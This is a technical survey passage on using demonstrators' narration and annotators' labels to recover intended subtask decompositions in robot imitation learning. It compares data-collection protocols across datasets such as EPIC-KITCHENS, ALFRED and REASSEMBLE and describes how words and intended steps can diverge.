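# Language narration and annotation as supervision for intended task decompositions

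## Demonstrations, subgoals and the reason for adding words

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, is a family of methods for teaching a machine a task from recordings of someone performing it. Each recording is called a demonstration, and the person performing the task is the demonstrator. The demonstrator may steer a robot arm from a distance, push the arm through the motion by hand, or do the task in front of a camera. These methods are useful because, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, people can often show a task that they could not program.

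The machine ends up with a policy, a rule that takes in what the robot currently observes and puts out an action. The most direct way to get one is behavior cloning. The recordings supply pairs, each made up of what the sensors registered at some moment and what the demonstrator did then. Training adjusts the policy until it gives the demonstrated actions high probability. In the notation of the survey *Physical AI* (2026), it minimizes

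−E[log π(a | h, g)],

where π is the policy, a the demonstrated action, h the history of observations and g the task, and the average E runs over the demonstrations. The other main branch, inverse reinforcement learning, first looks for a reward function (a score for states of the world) under which the demonstrated behavior would be close to the best possible, and then computes a policy that scores well.

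The cloning formula has no term for the demonstrator's purpose. Osa and colleagues describe, for example, a person who moves around an obstacle that the robot's sensors miss. The robot learns the detour and keeps making it even when there is no obstacle.

### Why long tasks get divided

A cloned policy makes small mistakes, and a mistake can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where further mistakes are more likely. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) works through a simple case in which the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step of an H-step task and never recovers from its first error. That error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps. The expected total loss is about εH²/2 when errors are rare, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the loss. The paper proves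 that no algorithm can avoid this growth without further assumptions. For continuous actions, such as joint positions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs settings that look harmless but in which the loss grows exponentially with the length of the task. Real policies can recover from mistakes, but these worst cases explain why people in this field worry about long tasks.

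A long task can also fail at any of its stages. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) had a two-armed robot pack three items into a ziploc bag, which means grasping each item, bringing it to the opening and inserting it. If each of these nine stages independently succeeded 90% of the time, the whole job would succeed less than 40% of the time. Their system therefore has two learned controllers. A high-level policy chooses the next subtask in words, based on the scene, and a low-level policy turns those words into movement. This split lets the high-level policy order a second try when a stage fails, though it doesn't make any single grasp more reliable.

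In this report, a subtask is a stretch of a demonstration that counts as one step of the task. Its subgoal is the state that the step is meant to bring about, and a boundary is the moment when one subtask ends and the next begins.

Dividing a task into subgoals can also save the teacher's time. In *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an expert first corrects the learner's choice of subgoal, and corrects individual actions only where the learner chose the right subgoal but failed to reach it. *Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space* (2025) reports a model that generated its own subtasks while setting a table and tidying a bedroom, tasks that each had more than five stages and took minutes to complete. It clearly outperformed two well-known policies, although only 1% of its training data had subtask labels. Those policies also differed from it in other ways, so its advantage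 can't be attributed to the subtasks alone.

A grip that works for fetching a bottle may be useless for pouring from it, so subtasks that each succeed alone can fail in sequence. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore argues for training policies directly on whole long tasks. The problem is a reason not to combine skills that the robot learned separately, but a much weaker reason to avoid subgoals, since the grip is wrong only because pouring comes next, and a learner needs some source for that information.

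Researchers now produce subtask labels in bulk. *PDRVLA* (2026) uses them for about 1.88 million recorded episodes, totaling 20,101 hours. Where the source datasets had no such labels, a vision-language model (a model that takes in images and text) generated them from sparsely sampled frames.

### Whose steps?

It is less clear where the boundaries should go. *Innata-0* (2026) gives a clear rule: "A goal defines a subtask boundary." Reaching for a piece of bread, grasping it and lifting it form one subtask, and placing it on a plate and letting go form the next. Two missed grasps followed by a successful one belong to the same subtask because all three attempts had the same goal. The rule seems right, but only someone who already knows the goal can apply it. Everyone knows the goal when the task is putting bread on a plate, but opinions differ in other tasks. *Segmentation of Robot Movements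 using Position and Contact Forces* (2019), which divides demonstrations automatically, notes that the success of a division is partly subjective and depends on the user and the context. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) still lists ambiguous boundaries among the problems of learning skills without explicit supervision.

Demonstrators, meanwhile, have divisions of their own. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people choose subgoals partly to make planning cheap. Someone who rarely walks from work to the post office may plan a route to a familiar café first, and from there to the post office. In their model the value of heading for a subgoal z from a position s is

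R(s, z) = Σ P(p, t | s, z) [R(p) − t],

where the sum runs over the plans p that the person's way of planning might produce and the times t it might take to find them. R(p) is the reward of the plan, which falls with every extra step. A good set of subgoals keeps the total value high across all the journeys that the person may have to make. One consequence is that the best division depends on the planner as well as on the task. On a small grid, a subgoal at the midpoint saves effort for two methods of systematic search and adds effort for a random walk. In an experiment with 806 people and 30 tasks laid out as networks of points, the model fitted people's answers better than two rival theories of what a decomposition is for.

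Such puzzles are quite different from packing a bag, but the café example applies to both. If the café is on the shortest route, a person who planned to go by way of it and a person who planned the whole walk at once will leave identical tracks. The intended decomposition is the division into subgoals that a demonstrator was following while acting, and it may leave no trace in the motion.

### The sponge and the pen

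Suppose a person steers a robot arm to pack a bag. A sponge lies in front of the bag's opening and a pen lies nearby. The arm lifts the sponge, puts it down on the left side of the table, picks up the pen and drops it into the bag, and then the recording ends.

Two people with different subgoals could have produced this recording, with exactly the same joint angles. One moved the sponge so that nothing would block the opening. The other wants to pack the sponge too, on top of the pen, so their subgoal was to have it on the left, ready to pack later.

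If the sponge starts at the far right of the table, away from the bag, a robot that has learned to clear the opening has nothing to clear and should go straight for the pen. A robot that has learned to set the sponge aside should move it to the left, deal with the pen, and then pack the sponge. A robot that has only cloned the motion might do either, or might close its gripper on the empty space in front of the bag. A hundred more recordings of the original scene would not help, because they would all fit both subgoals. Recordings with the sponge in other places would help, but someone would have to think of making them. Longer recordings that show the sponge going into the bag would be of limited help, since a person can push something out of the way and decide afterwards to pack it.

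*Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case, in which a person moves a cracker box into a storage area and then moves a bowl onto a stove. Storing the box may have been a goal, or the box may just have stood in the bowl's path. The method compares the box's actual path with the most efficient path for each purpose, and selects the purpose for which the actual path looks more efficient. On videos from a 96-video dataset of mock cooking tasks, it recovered the exact goal 47% of the time, compared with 24% for a baseline that counted every state the person brought about as intended. The researchers then gave a robot a goal inferred from a video in which the demonstrator had moved a sugar box. In the robot's kitchen the sugar box was already out of the way, and the robot left it alone, as it should if the purpose was to clear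 a path.

So motion carries some information about purpose, and a demonstrator who wants to be understood can put more into it. *Showing versus Doing* (2016) models a person heading for one of several goals on a grid while an observer tries to guess which. The model predicts that the person will favor the route that better rules out the other goals. Huang and colleagues assume demonstrators who communicate in this way, yet their method identified the exact goal less than half the time. An operator recording a fortieth bag may not be trying to communicate anything. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) improves inference from motion by having a model propose candidate purposes as short programs and score each by how sensible the demonstrated motion would have been for someone with that purpose. From a single demonstration, this raised the success rate in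 new scenes by 34 percentage points over planning with a vision-language model alone. But when two purposes call for exactly the same path, as with the sponge, only a prior guess about what people usually want can distinguish them.

### Intention, behavior and words

Many datasets therefore add a verbal account, which is anything anyone says or writes, at any time, about the steps of a demonstration. The verbal account is distinct from both the intended decomposition and the behavior (what the arm and the objects did). Any two of these three can agree while the third differs. In each of the following cases, suppose that the demonstrator wanted only to clear the opening.

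Someone watches the recording the next day and writes "sets sponge aside to pack later". The label fits everything on the screen, but the demonstrator intended something else.

In another session, the demonstrator says "clearing the opening" and intends to do it, but the gripper drops the sponge halfway, leaving part of the opening covered, and the pen squeezes past. The narration matches the demonstrator's intention, but the behavior doesn't achieve it. A learner that treats this segment as an example of clearing will learn to leave the opening partly blocked.

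Narration can also be wrong when the behavior matches the intention. For example, the demonstrator might clear the opening as planned but say "sponge in the bag" by a slip of the tongue. In a milder and probably more common error, the demonstrator says only "pen in the bag", which describes one step when the behavior had two.

A careful checker with the video can catch the dropped sponge and the slip of the tongue because in both cases the words don't match the video. The plausible label is harder to catch because it does match, and the dataset has no record of the intention to compare it with. This leaves the ambiguity that the words were supposed to remove.

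### The hope placed in language

There is good reason to think that words could remove the ambiguity about which parts of a demonstration are intended. Infants already treat the same motion differently according to the goal they see in it. In *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals* (Carpenter, Call and Tomasello, 2005), an adult made a toy mouse hop across a mat. When the mouse ended up in a toy house, the infants usually just put it in the house. When there was no house, they copied the hopping. An earlier study, *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions* (Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello, 1998), added spoken cues. Twenty infants watched a series of two-step actions in which an adult marked some actions with "There!" and others with "Woops!". They imitated almost twice as many of the actions marked "There!" as of those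 marked "Woops!". But the experimenters decided in advance which action got which word, so the result shows what a learner can do with a reliable cue and doesn't establish how reliable a demonstrator's own remarks are.

Roboticists hope for something similar. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) write in *Masked IRL* that "demonstrations show how to act, while language specifies what is important." A path that bends away from a laptop and toward a person fits a wish to avoid the laptop, a wish to stay near the person, or both. Saying "Stay away from the laptop" narrows down the possibilities. They add that people often say only "Stay away", so the robot has to infer from the path what to avoid. Robots can also use language to ask people for information. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot works out which features of the scene the demonstrations left open and asks about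 them in plain language, and the person responds with further demonstrations. In the bag example, the robot would naturally ask for a demonstration with the sponge somewhere else.

*The EPIC-KITCHENS Dataset* (Damen, Doughty and colleagues, 2020) expresses this hope most strongly. It describes 55 hours of first-person video by 32 people in their own kitchens. The participants narrated their own videos after recording, "thus reflecting true intention". The paper argues that they are better qualified to label the activity than an independent observer because they performed the actions. Participants did have access to their own reasons, which an observer lacks, but their narration may not report those reasons. "Move sponge", for example, is accurate under both readings of the action. People may also forget why they did something, or supply a reason afterwards that merely fits. The claim that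 narration reflects true intention is therefore best read as a testable hypothesis.

This raises two questions. The first, a technical one, is how loose phrases with approximate times or none can fix the moment at which one subtask ends and the next begins. The second is whether the boundaries obtained this way are the demonstrator's own. A good answer to the first does not settle the second, because labels can be consistent, precisely timed and useful for training without matching anything the demonstrator had in mind. As long as the sponge always starts in front of the bag, this mismatch will not show in the robot's performance.

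## How the words are collected

Whether the step boundaries in a dataset are the demonstrator's own depends first on who described the steps and when. Demonstrators who name a step before starting it can't yet know how it will turn out, but if they name it a week later while watching the video, they may describe what happened instead of what they intended. Someone else may also have divided the recording into steps before anyone described them. These differences tend to disappear in the finished dataset, where every label is a phrase with a timestamp.

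Narration is a demonstrator's own account of the steps, spoken before, during or after each one. A post-hoc label is a description someone else writes after the recording. A step instruction is given to the demonstrator, who then carries it out.

### Speaking before each step

Shi and colleagues trained a bag-packing robot on demonstrations by operators who announced each step before performing it. The operator held down a foot pedal, said something like "pick up the sponge" into a microphone, released the pedal and then moved a pair of control arms, which the robot's arms copied. Whisper, a speech recognition model, turned the audio into text, and a program matched the text to the robot's motion. More commonly, someone watches the video afterwards and enters a start and end time for every skill, which the team considered too laborious for long tasks with many short steps.

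Their recordings did have many short steps. The 1,170 bag-packing demonstrations contain 41,517 labeled segments, or about 35 each, for the task of putting three objects into a bag. Some segments come from commands like "move to the left" and "wiggle", which help with a poor grasp or an object caught on the bag. These segments are used in training like any others, but the speaker doesn't state their subgoals, such as getting the gripper over the sponge.

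The operators had a separate pedal for corrections, which they pressed when something had gone wrong and they were about to repair it. This gave the researchers a simple way to remove the segment before each correction, so that the robot would not learn to make the mistake. The pedal also records the demonstrator's judgment, made within seconds, that the arm had not done what they wanted, which is otherwise hard to get. If the gripper drops the sponge halfway across the opening, a press marks the drop as unintended. However, an operator may not press the pedal if the task succeeds despite an error.

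Half-trained policies make different mistakes from human operators, so the team also ran such policies, noted when an operator wanted to tell the robot something, and recorded demonstrations of those corrections. The list of subtasks in this dataset therefore partly reflects what the robot was bad at.

An announcement made before the movement is good evidence of a plan, because the outcome can't have influenced it. It is weaker evidence of how the operator would have divided the task without speaking, because someone who would have grasped, lifted and inserted a sponge in one go now has to decide whether to stop and speak in between.

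*Interactive Task Encoding System for Learning-from-Observation* (Wake, Kanehira and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method that uses pauses instead of pedals to separate steps. In this "stop-and-go demonstration", a person performs the task by hand in front of a depth camera, holding still between steps to say what comes next. The software measures how much the brightness of the image changes from frame to frame, smooths the resulting curve and treats each low point as a pause. It cuts the video and sound there and shows the pieces to the user, who can discard irrelevant ones and merge any that belong together. If the software misses a pause, the user has to demonstrate again.

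Here the demonstrator decides when to pause but has little control over what counts as a step. To move an object across a table, the demonstrator must pause after approaching it, grasping it, lifting it, carrying it, placing it, releasing it and returning the hand to rest. Most of these steps come from a classification of how surroundings constrain an object's motion, and the pauses are meant to make people teach in units that the robot can execute. When a shelf was in the way, the user split a single carrying movement into several, each with its own instruction, so that the robot would go around the shelf. Few people would count those as separate steps unprompted. The boundaries are deliberate and easy to find, but they are evidence of how well a person has learned the robot's units.

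Wake and colleagues had people alternate between speaking and moving because they expected that doing both at once, a form of dual tasking, would be hard for inexperienced users, especially elderly ones.

### Speaking during the task

Other teams accept that extra load. In *REASSEMBLE* (Sliwowski, Jadav and colleagues, 2025), operators used a robot arm to assemble and take apart a standard test board with pegs, gears and electrical plugs. They steered the arm with a device that let them feel the forces on the gripper. While steering, they said aloud what they were doing and pressed a key to mark each boundary between segments. People later checked the labels against the video and corrected errors. The dataset has 4,551 segments, which last about ten seconds on average.

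The words themselves contain much less information, because operators described everything with four verbs (pick, insert, remove and place) and the names of seventeen objects. The researchers kept the list of verbs short to limit the mental effort of labeling while steering. The short list also makes transcription errors, such as "the sub" for the D-SUB connector, easy to spot, because only 68 combinations of verb and object are valid.

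After the recording was finished, the team labeled the actions by hand with nine finer-grained skills. For example, "align" is the searching movement that brings a plug into line with its socket, and "nudge" is a gentle push that frees a stuck peg. The average action contains 2.2 of these skills, and some insertions contain as many as ten. The narration doesn't show whether the operators thought of finding the socket as a separate step, because "align" was not one of their words.

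In *SuperSuit* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the operator wears an exoskeleton whose arm joints correspond to the robot's, and describes the current subtask in ordinary language into a headset microphone. The robot may follow the movements live or be absent. The operator uses no key or pedal. Operators often describe an action before or after they perform it, so the researchers do not assume that words and movements coincide. A program looks for changes in the motion, such as pauses, grasps and switches from one arm to the other. A language model receives a summary of these changes and the timed transcript, and proposes where each subtask begins and ends. A human annotator corrects the times and the wording. This took an average of 15 seconds per episode, compared with 37 seconds for annotation entirely by hand.

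A boundary in this dataset may come from the operator's words, the motion or the annotator's opinion, and the finished label doesn't show which. The annotator also works from a fixed list of subtasks for each task. All 100 crate-stacking episodes in the team's audit have five subtasks. If an operator thought of lifting and carrying the crate as a single step, the labels would probably follow the list instead. The system stores the original audio, so someone could check what the operator said.

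The most natural explanations come from *Ego-Exo4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2023), which filmed 740 people performing skilled activities, including cooking, bicycle repair, dance and rock climbing. Participants mostly worked without narrating, but about a tenth of the recordings are extra "narrate-and-act" takes, in which they explain what they are doing and why, as in a how-to video. For strenuous activities such as dancing and climbing, they spoke just before or just after the action. The researchers limited narration to extra takes because they wanted people to carry out most tasks without pausing and expected narration to slow them down.

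In these narrations, people explain their own reasons at about the time they act, so the narrations seem to be the best evidence of intended decompositions in any of these datasets. However, people perform the narrated takes separately, for an imagined pupil, so applying the narration to the silent takes assumes that they divided the task the same way when they had nothing to explain. The speech has timestamps, but the participants do not mark where a step ends. For some of the activities, the start and end of key steps come from separate manual annotation.

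### Narrating one's own video

Damen and colleagues collected all the words after filming so that the 32 EPIC-KITCHENS participants could cook without thinking about labels. The participants, all unpaid volunteers, filmed every visit to their kitchen for at least three days in a row. They watched and narrated the videos only after finishing all their recordings, so some were describing a breakfast from several days before. They spoke instead of writing because speaking is much faster, which made them more willing to do the job.

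Participants received short instructions to use a present-tense verb and an object, as in "wash carrot", and to say "and" for actions that happen together. They could mention a long action again, for example with "still stirring soup". They produced 39,596 narrations averaging 2.8 words, one for every 4.9 seconds of video. Automatic transcription failed on such short phrases, so crowd workers typed them out and translated those in other languages.

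Participants were not instructed to give reasons, which further weakens the claim that the narrations reflect "true intention". They also gave one sentence per video about the overall activity, such as "cooking Indian egg curry while cleaning dishes". Most subgoals fall between that sentence and the two-word phrases in level of detail, and participants were not asked to describe that level.

The narration gave only rough times, so the researchers gave the phrases to crowd workers in batches of up to ten. Four workers marked the start and end of each action. An action had to last at least half a second and could not start before the previous one did, but two actions could overlap. To combine the four answers, the researchers used a measure of agreement called intersection over union (IoU), which is the time that two intervals share divided by the total time that they cover together. If A(j)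 is the interval from worker j, that worker's agreement with the group is

α(j) = ¼ Σ IoU(A(j), A(k)),

where the sum runs over all four workers k. The procedure takes the worker with the highest α and finds the colleague whose interval matches theirs best. If the IoU of these two intervals is above 0.5, the final segment is their union. Otherwise the best worker's interval stands alone. Simpler rules, such as averaging the start and end times, suffered too much from outliers.

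A segment chosen this way is a reasonable estimate of when viewers would say the carrot was being washed. The demonstrator supplied the phrase but did not choose when the segment starts or ends. Segments can overlap or leave gaps, so they do not strictly divide the recording into steps. Anyone who needs the moment when one subtask ends and the next begins has to infer it from the segments.

Five years later, Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues (2025) asked for more from their nine participants in *HD-EPIC*, who together recorded 41 hours of video and each spent about 50 hours on recording, reviewing and describing. The participants paused their own videos whenever they saw an action and said what they had done, adding how and why where relevant. For example, one participant explained that they had switched from the dishwashing brush to the abrasive side of the sponge to clean a saucepan "because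 the food bits are hard to remove".

The dataset has 59,454 actions, which last two seconds on average. The researchers found a clause about how in 16,004 narrations and one about why in 11,540, so only about one action in five has a stated reason, even though people were explicitly asked for one. Many of the other actions, such as opening a drawer, are probably too ordinary to need a reason. "Why" is still the right question for the sponge in front of the bag, as long as the reason the person gives days later is the one they had at the time.

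Crowd workers again marked where each action starts and ends, with at least three on each batch and more where they disagreed. But the participants themselves supplied the recipes for the 69 dishes they had made, with the source and any changes, and gave a start and end time for every step. The recipes have 6.6 steps on average, and these steps are much closer to subgoals than two-second actions are. A recipe from a website is also a decomposition that existed before the cooking started. Together with the cook's changes, it is about as close to a written plan as these datasets come, although the participants reported the changes afterwards and may have made some of them on the spot.

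### Labels written by other people

When outsiders write the descriptions, it matters whether they choose the segments or receive them already cut. In *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), the annotators received them already cut. The dataset's 8,055 demonstrations take place in a simulated home and average 50 actions each. They come from a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, such as a heated potato on a table top. The researchers took the subgoals from the planner's plan and marked the matching stretches with colored bars below the video. At least three crowd workers per demonstration then wrote an instruction for each bar, as if to a "smart robot", and one sentence for the overall goal.

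ALFRED's labels therefore can't show where people would divide a task, but they can show how people describe a step whose purpose is recorded, because a planner's intended decomposition is the list of subgoals in its plan. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (2025) reprints one worker's description of a potato-heating task, which begins "Turn right, turn right, walk past the sink". The purpose of this walk was to fetch a knife, and the plan treats it as one subgoal, but the worker described the route turn by turn. A robot starting from the other side of the kitchen would need the subgoal and couldn't use the turns.

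Two people watching the same clip may also describe different aspects of it. Wake and colleagues collected sentences from crowd workers to train the part of their system that recognizes spoken instructions. For a video of someone washing a plate, one worker wrote "Wipe the dish with the sponge in an anti-clockwise direction", and another "Clean the plate with the sponge in your hand". The first sentence emphasizes the motion and the second the result. Both are accurate, and neither worker could ask the person in the video whether the direction mattered.

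For ALFRED, Shridhar and colleagues had at least two other workers read the three descriptions of each demonstration, without the video, and say whether one of them described different actions. If most of the workers picked the same description, the researchers discarded it and had someone write a replacement. The discarded descriptions typically named the wrong object or the wrong direction. This check compares the descriptions only with one another, so it would not catch a mistake that all three shared.

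*Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2020) uses randomly chosen segments of "play", long recordings of demonstrations that are not organized around set tasks. The researchers draw random windows from these recordings and pair some of them with a "hindsight instruction", a command written afterwards to fit what happened in the window. Annotators can phrase the command as they like, and many windows never get one. For example, if a window opens with the sponge already in the gripper and closes as the gripper reaches the pen, an annotator might write "put the sponge on the left and go to the pen". That command fits the motion, but the window need not start or end where anyone would divide the task. The method does not claim to identify what the operator intended, which isn't necessary for teaching a robot to follow commands.

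In *Ego4D* (2021), a large collection of first-person video, the annotators choose which moments to describe. Two people independently go through each clip of up to five minutes, pause whenever something happens, mark the time and type a short description. Each mark is a single point in time, so it shows when an observer noticed an event but not how long the event lasted. The two sets of descriptions for each clip can be compared to see where observers differ.

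Grauman and colleagues used the same approach for *Ego-Exo4D*. Their annotators wrote 432,000 short sentences such as "C picks up a wrench", where C is the person wearing the camera. The researchers asked for one verb per sentence where possible. That rule alone tends to split the activity into small visible actions, whatever the wearer's plan was. The researchers also hired 52 coaches and teachers to watch the videos and comment on how well the participants performed, about seven times per minute of video.

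The three kinds of account can differ widely, as the paper's dance example shows. The annotator writes that the dancer "steps forward while shimmying her shoulders". The dancer's own narration, "left forward, right back for one phrase 1234", groups the steps by musical phrase. The expert comments on how the movement should look, saying that her palm should be facing the ground. Only the dancer's words refer to a unit longer than a single movement, and that unit would be hard to find from the video with the sound off.

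Sliwowski and colleagues compare their dataset with thirteen others, including the large robot collections Language-Table (594,000 demonstrations), DROID (76,000) and BridgeData V2 (60,100). Their comparison covers sensors, robots, the number of verbs and how people controlled the robot, but not who wrote the descriptions or who chose the segments. Anyone who wants to use the labels as evidence of intention would need to know both. In some 2026 datasets, models do part of this work, drafting the boundaries for *SuperSuit* and supplying the subtask labels that some of PDRVLA's source datasets lacked.

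### Instructions given in advance

The step labels can also be written first, as a script that the recording has to follow. Many older video datasets began this way. For Charades-Ego, as Grauman and colleagues describe it, 71 crowd workers filmed themselves acting out scenes such as "type on laptop, then pick up a pillow".

Damen and colleagues object that giving people instructions changes their behavior. People following instructions do one step after another, whereas in their own kitchens they do several things at once, search for things, stop to think and change their minds. This is a serious drawback for studying everyday life, but it matters less for teaching a robot to pack a bag, where the researcher may want a clean sequence of steps.

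Step instructions are strong evidence of what a demonstrator was trying to do, provided the demonstrator was cooperative and understood them. But the scriptwriter chose how to divide the task, and the purpose of each step may also be the scriptwriter's rather than the demonstrator's. A demonstrator who hears "move the sponge to the left" and then "put the pen in the bag" can do both without knowing whether the sponge was in the way or was to go in later. An instruction that states the subgoal instead of only the movement, such as "clear the opening", would make the purpose clear but leave the demonstrator to decide where the sponge goes.

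The table compares the protocols.

| Protocol | Who supplies the words, and when | Who sets the boundaries | What the words are evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Operator, before each step | Operator, by speaking before each step | The operator's next planned movement; with the correction pedal, that the last one went wrong |
| Wake and colleagues | Demonstrator, during pauses | Demonstrator, by holding still; software finds the pauses | The next step, in the robot's units |
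| Sliwowski and colleagues | Operator, while steering | Operator, by key press; researchers add finer skills later | Which of four actions is under way, and on which object |
| Chen and colleagues | Operator, while moving | A model proposes, an annotator corrects | The operator's view of the current subtask, after editing |
| Grauman and colleagues, narrate-and-act | Participant, during an extra take (or just before or after it) | Separate manual annotation, for some activities | What the participant would tell a learner, with reasons |
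| Damen and colleagues | Participant, after all recording | Four crowd workers per action | What the participant recognizes in their own video |
| Perrett and colleagues | Participant, after recording | Crowd workers for actions, participant for recipe steps | The same, with a remembered reason for about one action in five |
| Shridhar and colleagues | At least three crowd workers, afterwards | The planner's subgoals | How observers describe a segment chosen for them |
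| *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* | Annotators, afterwards | Random choice of window | A command that the behavior would satisfy |
| *Ego4D* | Two annotators per clip, afterwards | Annotators mark moments, without start and end times | What observers notice, and when |
| Scripted recordings | Script writer, beforehand | The script sets the order of the steps | What the demonstrator was trying to carry out |

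## What demonstrators say, leave out and say at the wrong time

When people narrate a demonstration freely, much of what they say doesn't name a step, and they leave many steps unmentioned. When they do name a step, they may do so early or late, or describe what happened instead of what they were trying to do. Any of these problems can put a boundary between steps in the wrong place or attach the wrong subgoal to part of the demonstration.

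### Talking to a Sawyer robot

Saran, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Acoustic Patterns of Human Teachers Demonstrating Manipulation Tasks to Robots*, recorded unrestricted speech from 20 students who taught two tasks to a Sawyer, a one-armed robot with a gripper. They analyzed speech from 18, because network problems spoiled the recordings of the other two. One task was to open a box by pressing a button on its lid, take out a green block, close the box and set the block on top. The other was to cut a wooden banana into three pieces with a wooden knife without disturbing the fruit around it. Each student taught each task in two ways, by pushing the robot's arm through the motions (kinesthetic teaching) and by doing the task with their own hands in view of the robot's cameras.

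The researchers asked half of the students to say aloud what they intended as they worked. They told the other half only that the robot could watch and listen. The table gives the average share of a demonstration that students spent speaking.

| | Told only that the robot could hear | Asked to narrate |
|---|---|---|
| Kinesthetic teaching | 28% | 72% |
| Own hands | 58% | 90% |

The researchers had expected the request to make little difference. They had also expected more speech during kinesthetic teaching, on the theory that people use extra channels of communication when a task is hard. Neither prediction held. Their explanation is that teachers often struggled to position the arm and stopped talking while they concentrated.

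People varied widely around these averages. Among the students who had not been asked to narrate, speech covered 37% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. A spread that wide means that some were almost silent while others talked most of the time, so anyone who relies on volunteered remarks will get very little from some demonstrators.

If people talked during steps and fell silent between them, the silences would mark the boundaries. To test this, annotators marked the start and end of every utterance, subtask and error. The subtasks came from fixed lists, 18 for the box and nine for the banana, and a robot could learn each one separately, such as grasping the button on the lid. The test therefore compares speech with steps defined for the robot, which may differ from the steps the teacher had in mind.

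Narrators using their own hands spoke 90% of the time within subtasks and 42% of the time between them. In kinesthetic teaching the figures were 68% and 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So silences are weak evidence of subtask boundaries when a person is moving a robot, as most of the operators in the previous section were.

Errors took up between a fifth and a quarter of kinesthetic teaching time. Teachers who were narrating talked less during errors, for 57% of the time compared with 70% otherwise, although the researchers had expected speech to become more emphatic. Their speech did sound more emotional. Annotators heard frustration for 15% of the error time and 1% of the rest, and surprise for 19% and 4%, but with only nine people these differences weren't statistically significant. The teachers also said things like "oops!" Those who had not been asked to narrate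 showed no audible frustration, so a system that uses speech to detect errors may miss them unless someone has asked the demonstrator to talk.

Saran and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell from one-second windows of sound whether a subtask or an error was under way. They scored the classifiers by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. With the best combination of sound features, the classifiers scored 0.79 to 0.91 for subtasks and 0.82 to 0.89 for errors. A baseline that always gave the same answer scored below 0.5.

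These scores probably overstate how well the method works. Some of the features were labels such as "frustration" or "normal speech", which the annotators assigned alongside the subtasks and errors they were marking, so the presence of a label may reveal what the classifier was supposed to predict. With only pitch, loudness and timing, the scores fell to 0.60–0.72 for subtasks and about 0.55 for errors, mostly below those of a classifier that used only the video. The researchers also split the windows at random, so the training data probably included every test speaker. The sound of a voice does seem to carry some information about steps and errors, but it is unclear how much of it would help with a new speaker.

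### What teachers talk about

Saran and colleagues compared how widely the meanings of the words varied in each condition and found no significant difference. That measure can't distinguish a sentence that states a goal from one that doesn't. Two smaller studies looked at what people actually said.

In *Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Ajaykumar and Huang, 2023), 11 people spoke aloud while guiding a robot arm through six tasks, including stacking, pouring and inserting objects. The paper gives examples of their remarks but no counts. Some remarks named the next step. Others restricted how to do it, as when one person said they needed to "gently pick it up without hurting the other two paper boxes". One participant repeated "close close close close" for as long as the gripper was closing. Another began by summarizing the whole task, including the order in which to insert the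 colored pieces. Participants also gave reasons, such as bringing the arm closer because the objects would otherwise fall off to the side.

Some of the talk wasn't about the task. One participant said "let's see how we can move these things" while working out which way the joints turned. The person was still learning how the arm worked, so a robot shouldn't copy that motion. The remark names no subgoal, but it is valuable because it helps identify motion to exclude.

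In Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021), *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, ten people taught a researcher, who openly played the part of a robot, to build walls from colored blocks. Teacher and researcher worked over a video call in a simulated scene where both could move the blocks with a mouse. Of the teachers' 576 turns, 493 were addressed to the robot and 83 were thinking out loud. The researchers sorted what the teachers were doing into introducing something new, expanding on it, testing the learner, correcting it and revising their own instructions. One teacher finished in 46 turns, while another took 223.

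A demonstrator's utterances don't always correspond to separate steps in the task. One teacher said to put down a block, put the next one directly beside it, and carry on in the same way, and only then added that the blocks should form a horizontal line. That constraint applies to every placement, including those already made. A program that matched each sentence to the few seconds around it would treat the constraint as an extra step near the end of building the wall. Another teacher asked for an action and immediately said "Cancel that", which leaves the learner to work out how much of the previous instruction to ignore.

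The learner in this study replied to the demonstrators, and replies such as "I don't understand" prompted some of their corrections. People recording demonstrations for a silent robot would probably correct themselves less, but they would still have reason to mention constraints and goals, which often apply to more than one step. Free-form speech can therefore be richer evidence of purpose than a sequence of step names, but using it requires deciding what kind of remark each sentence is.

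### Where words and steps come apart

There are at least five ways in which a verbal account can diverge from the steps that a demonstrator intended. In the bag-packing example, they might look like this:

- Omission: the demonstrator moves the sponge out of the way without mentioning it.
- Mistiming: the demonstrator says "clearing the opening" when the gripper is already closing on the pen.
- Speech with no visible counterpart: the demonstrator says "the sponge has to go on top", but the recording ends before anything goes on top.
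- An outcome in place of an aim: the gripper drops the sponge halfway, and an annotator writes "moves sponge to the middle of the table".
- A reason from hindsight: the demonstrator clears the opening and only later decides to pack the sponge, but someone who has watched to the end writes that packing it was the plan all along.

### Steps that nobody mentions

Damen and colleagues noticed that people narrating their own kitchen videos named "open" actions more often than the matching "close" actions. They suggest that by the time a cupboard door closes, the narrator's attention has moved on to the next goal, but they didn't test this. When they scored action recognition systems, they counted only narrated actions, which is fair to the systems but doesn't recover the missing steps.

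The video still shows the demonstrator closing the cupboard. If the labels are "open cupboard", "take plate" and "put plate on table", the closing falls inside one of these segments or in a gap between them. A robot trained on the segments might learn that closing a door is part of carrying a plate, or might never learn to close the door on request.

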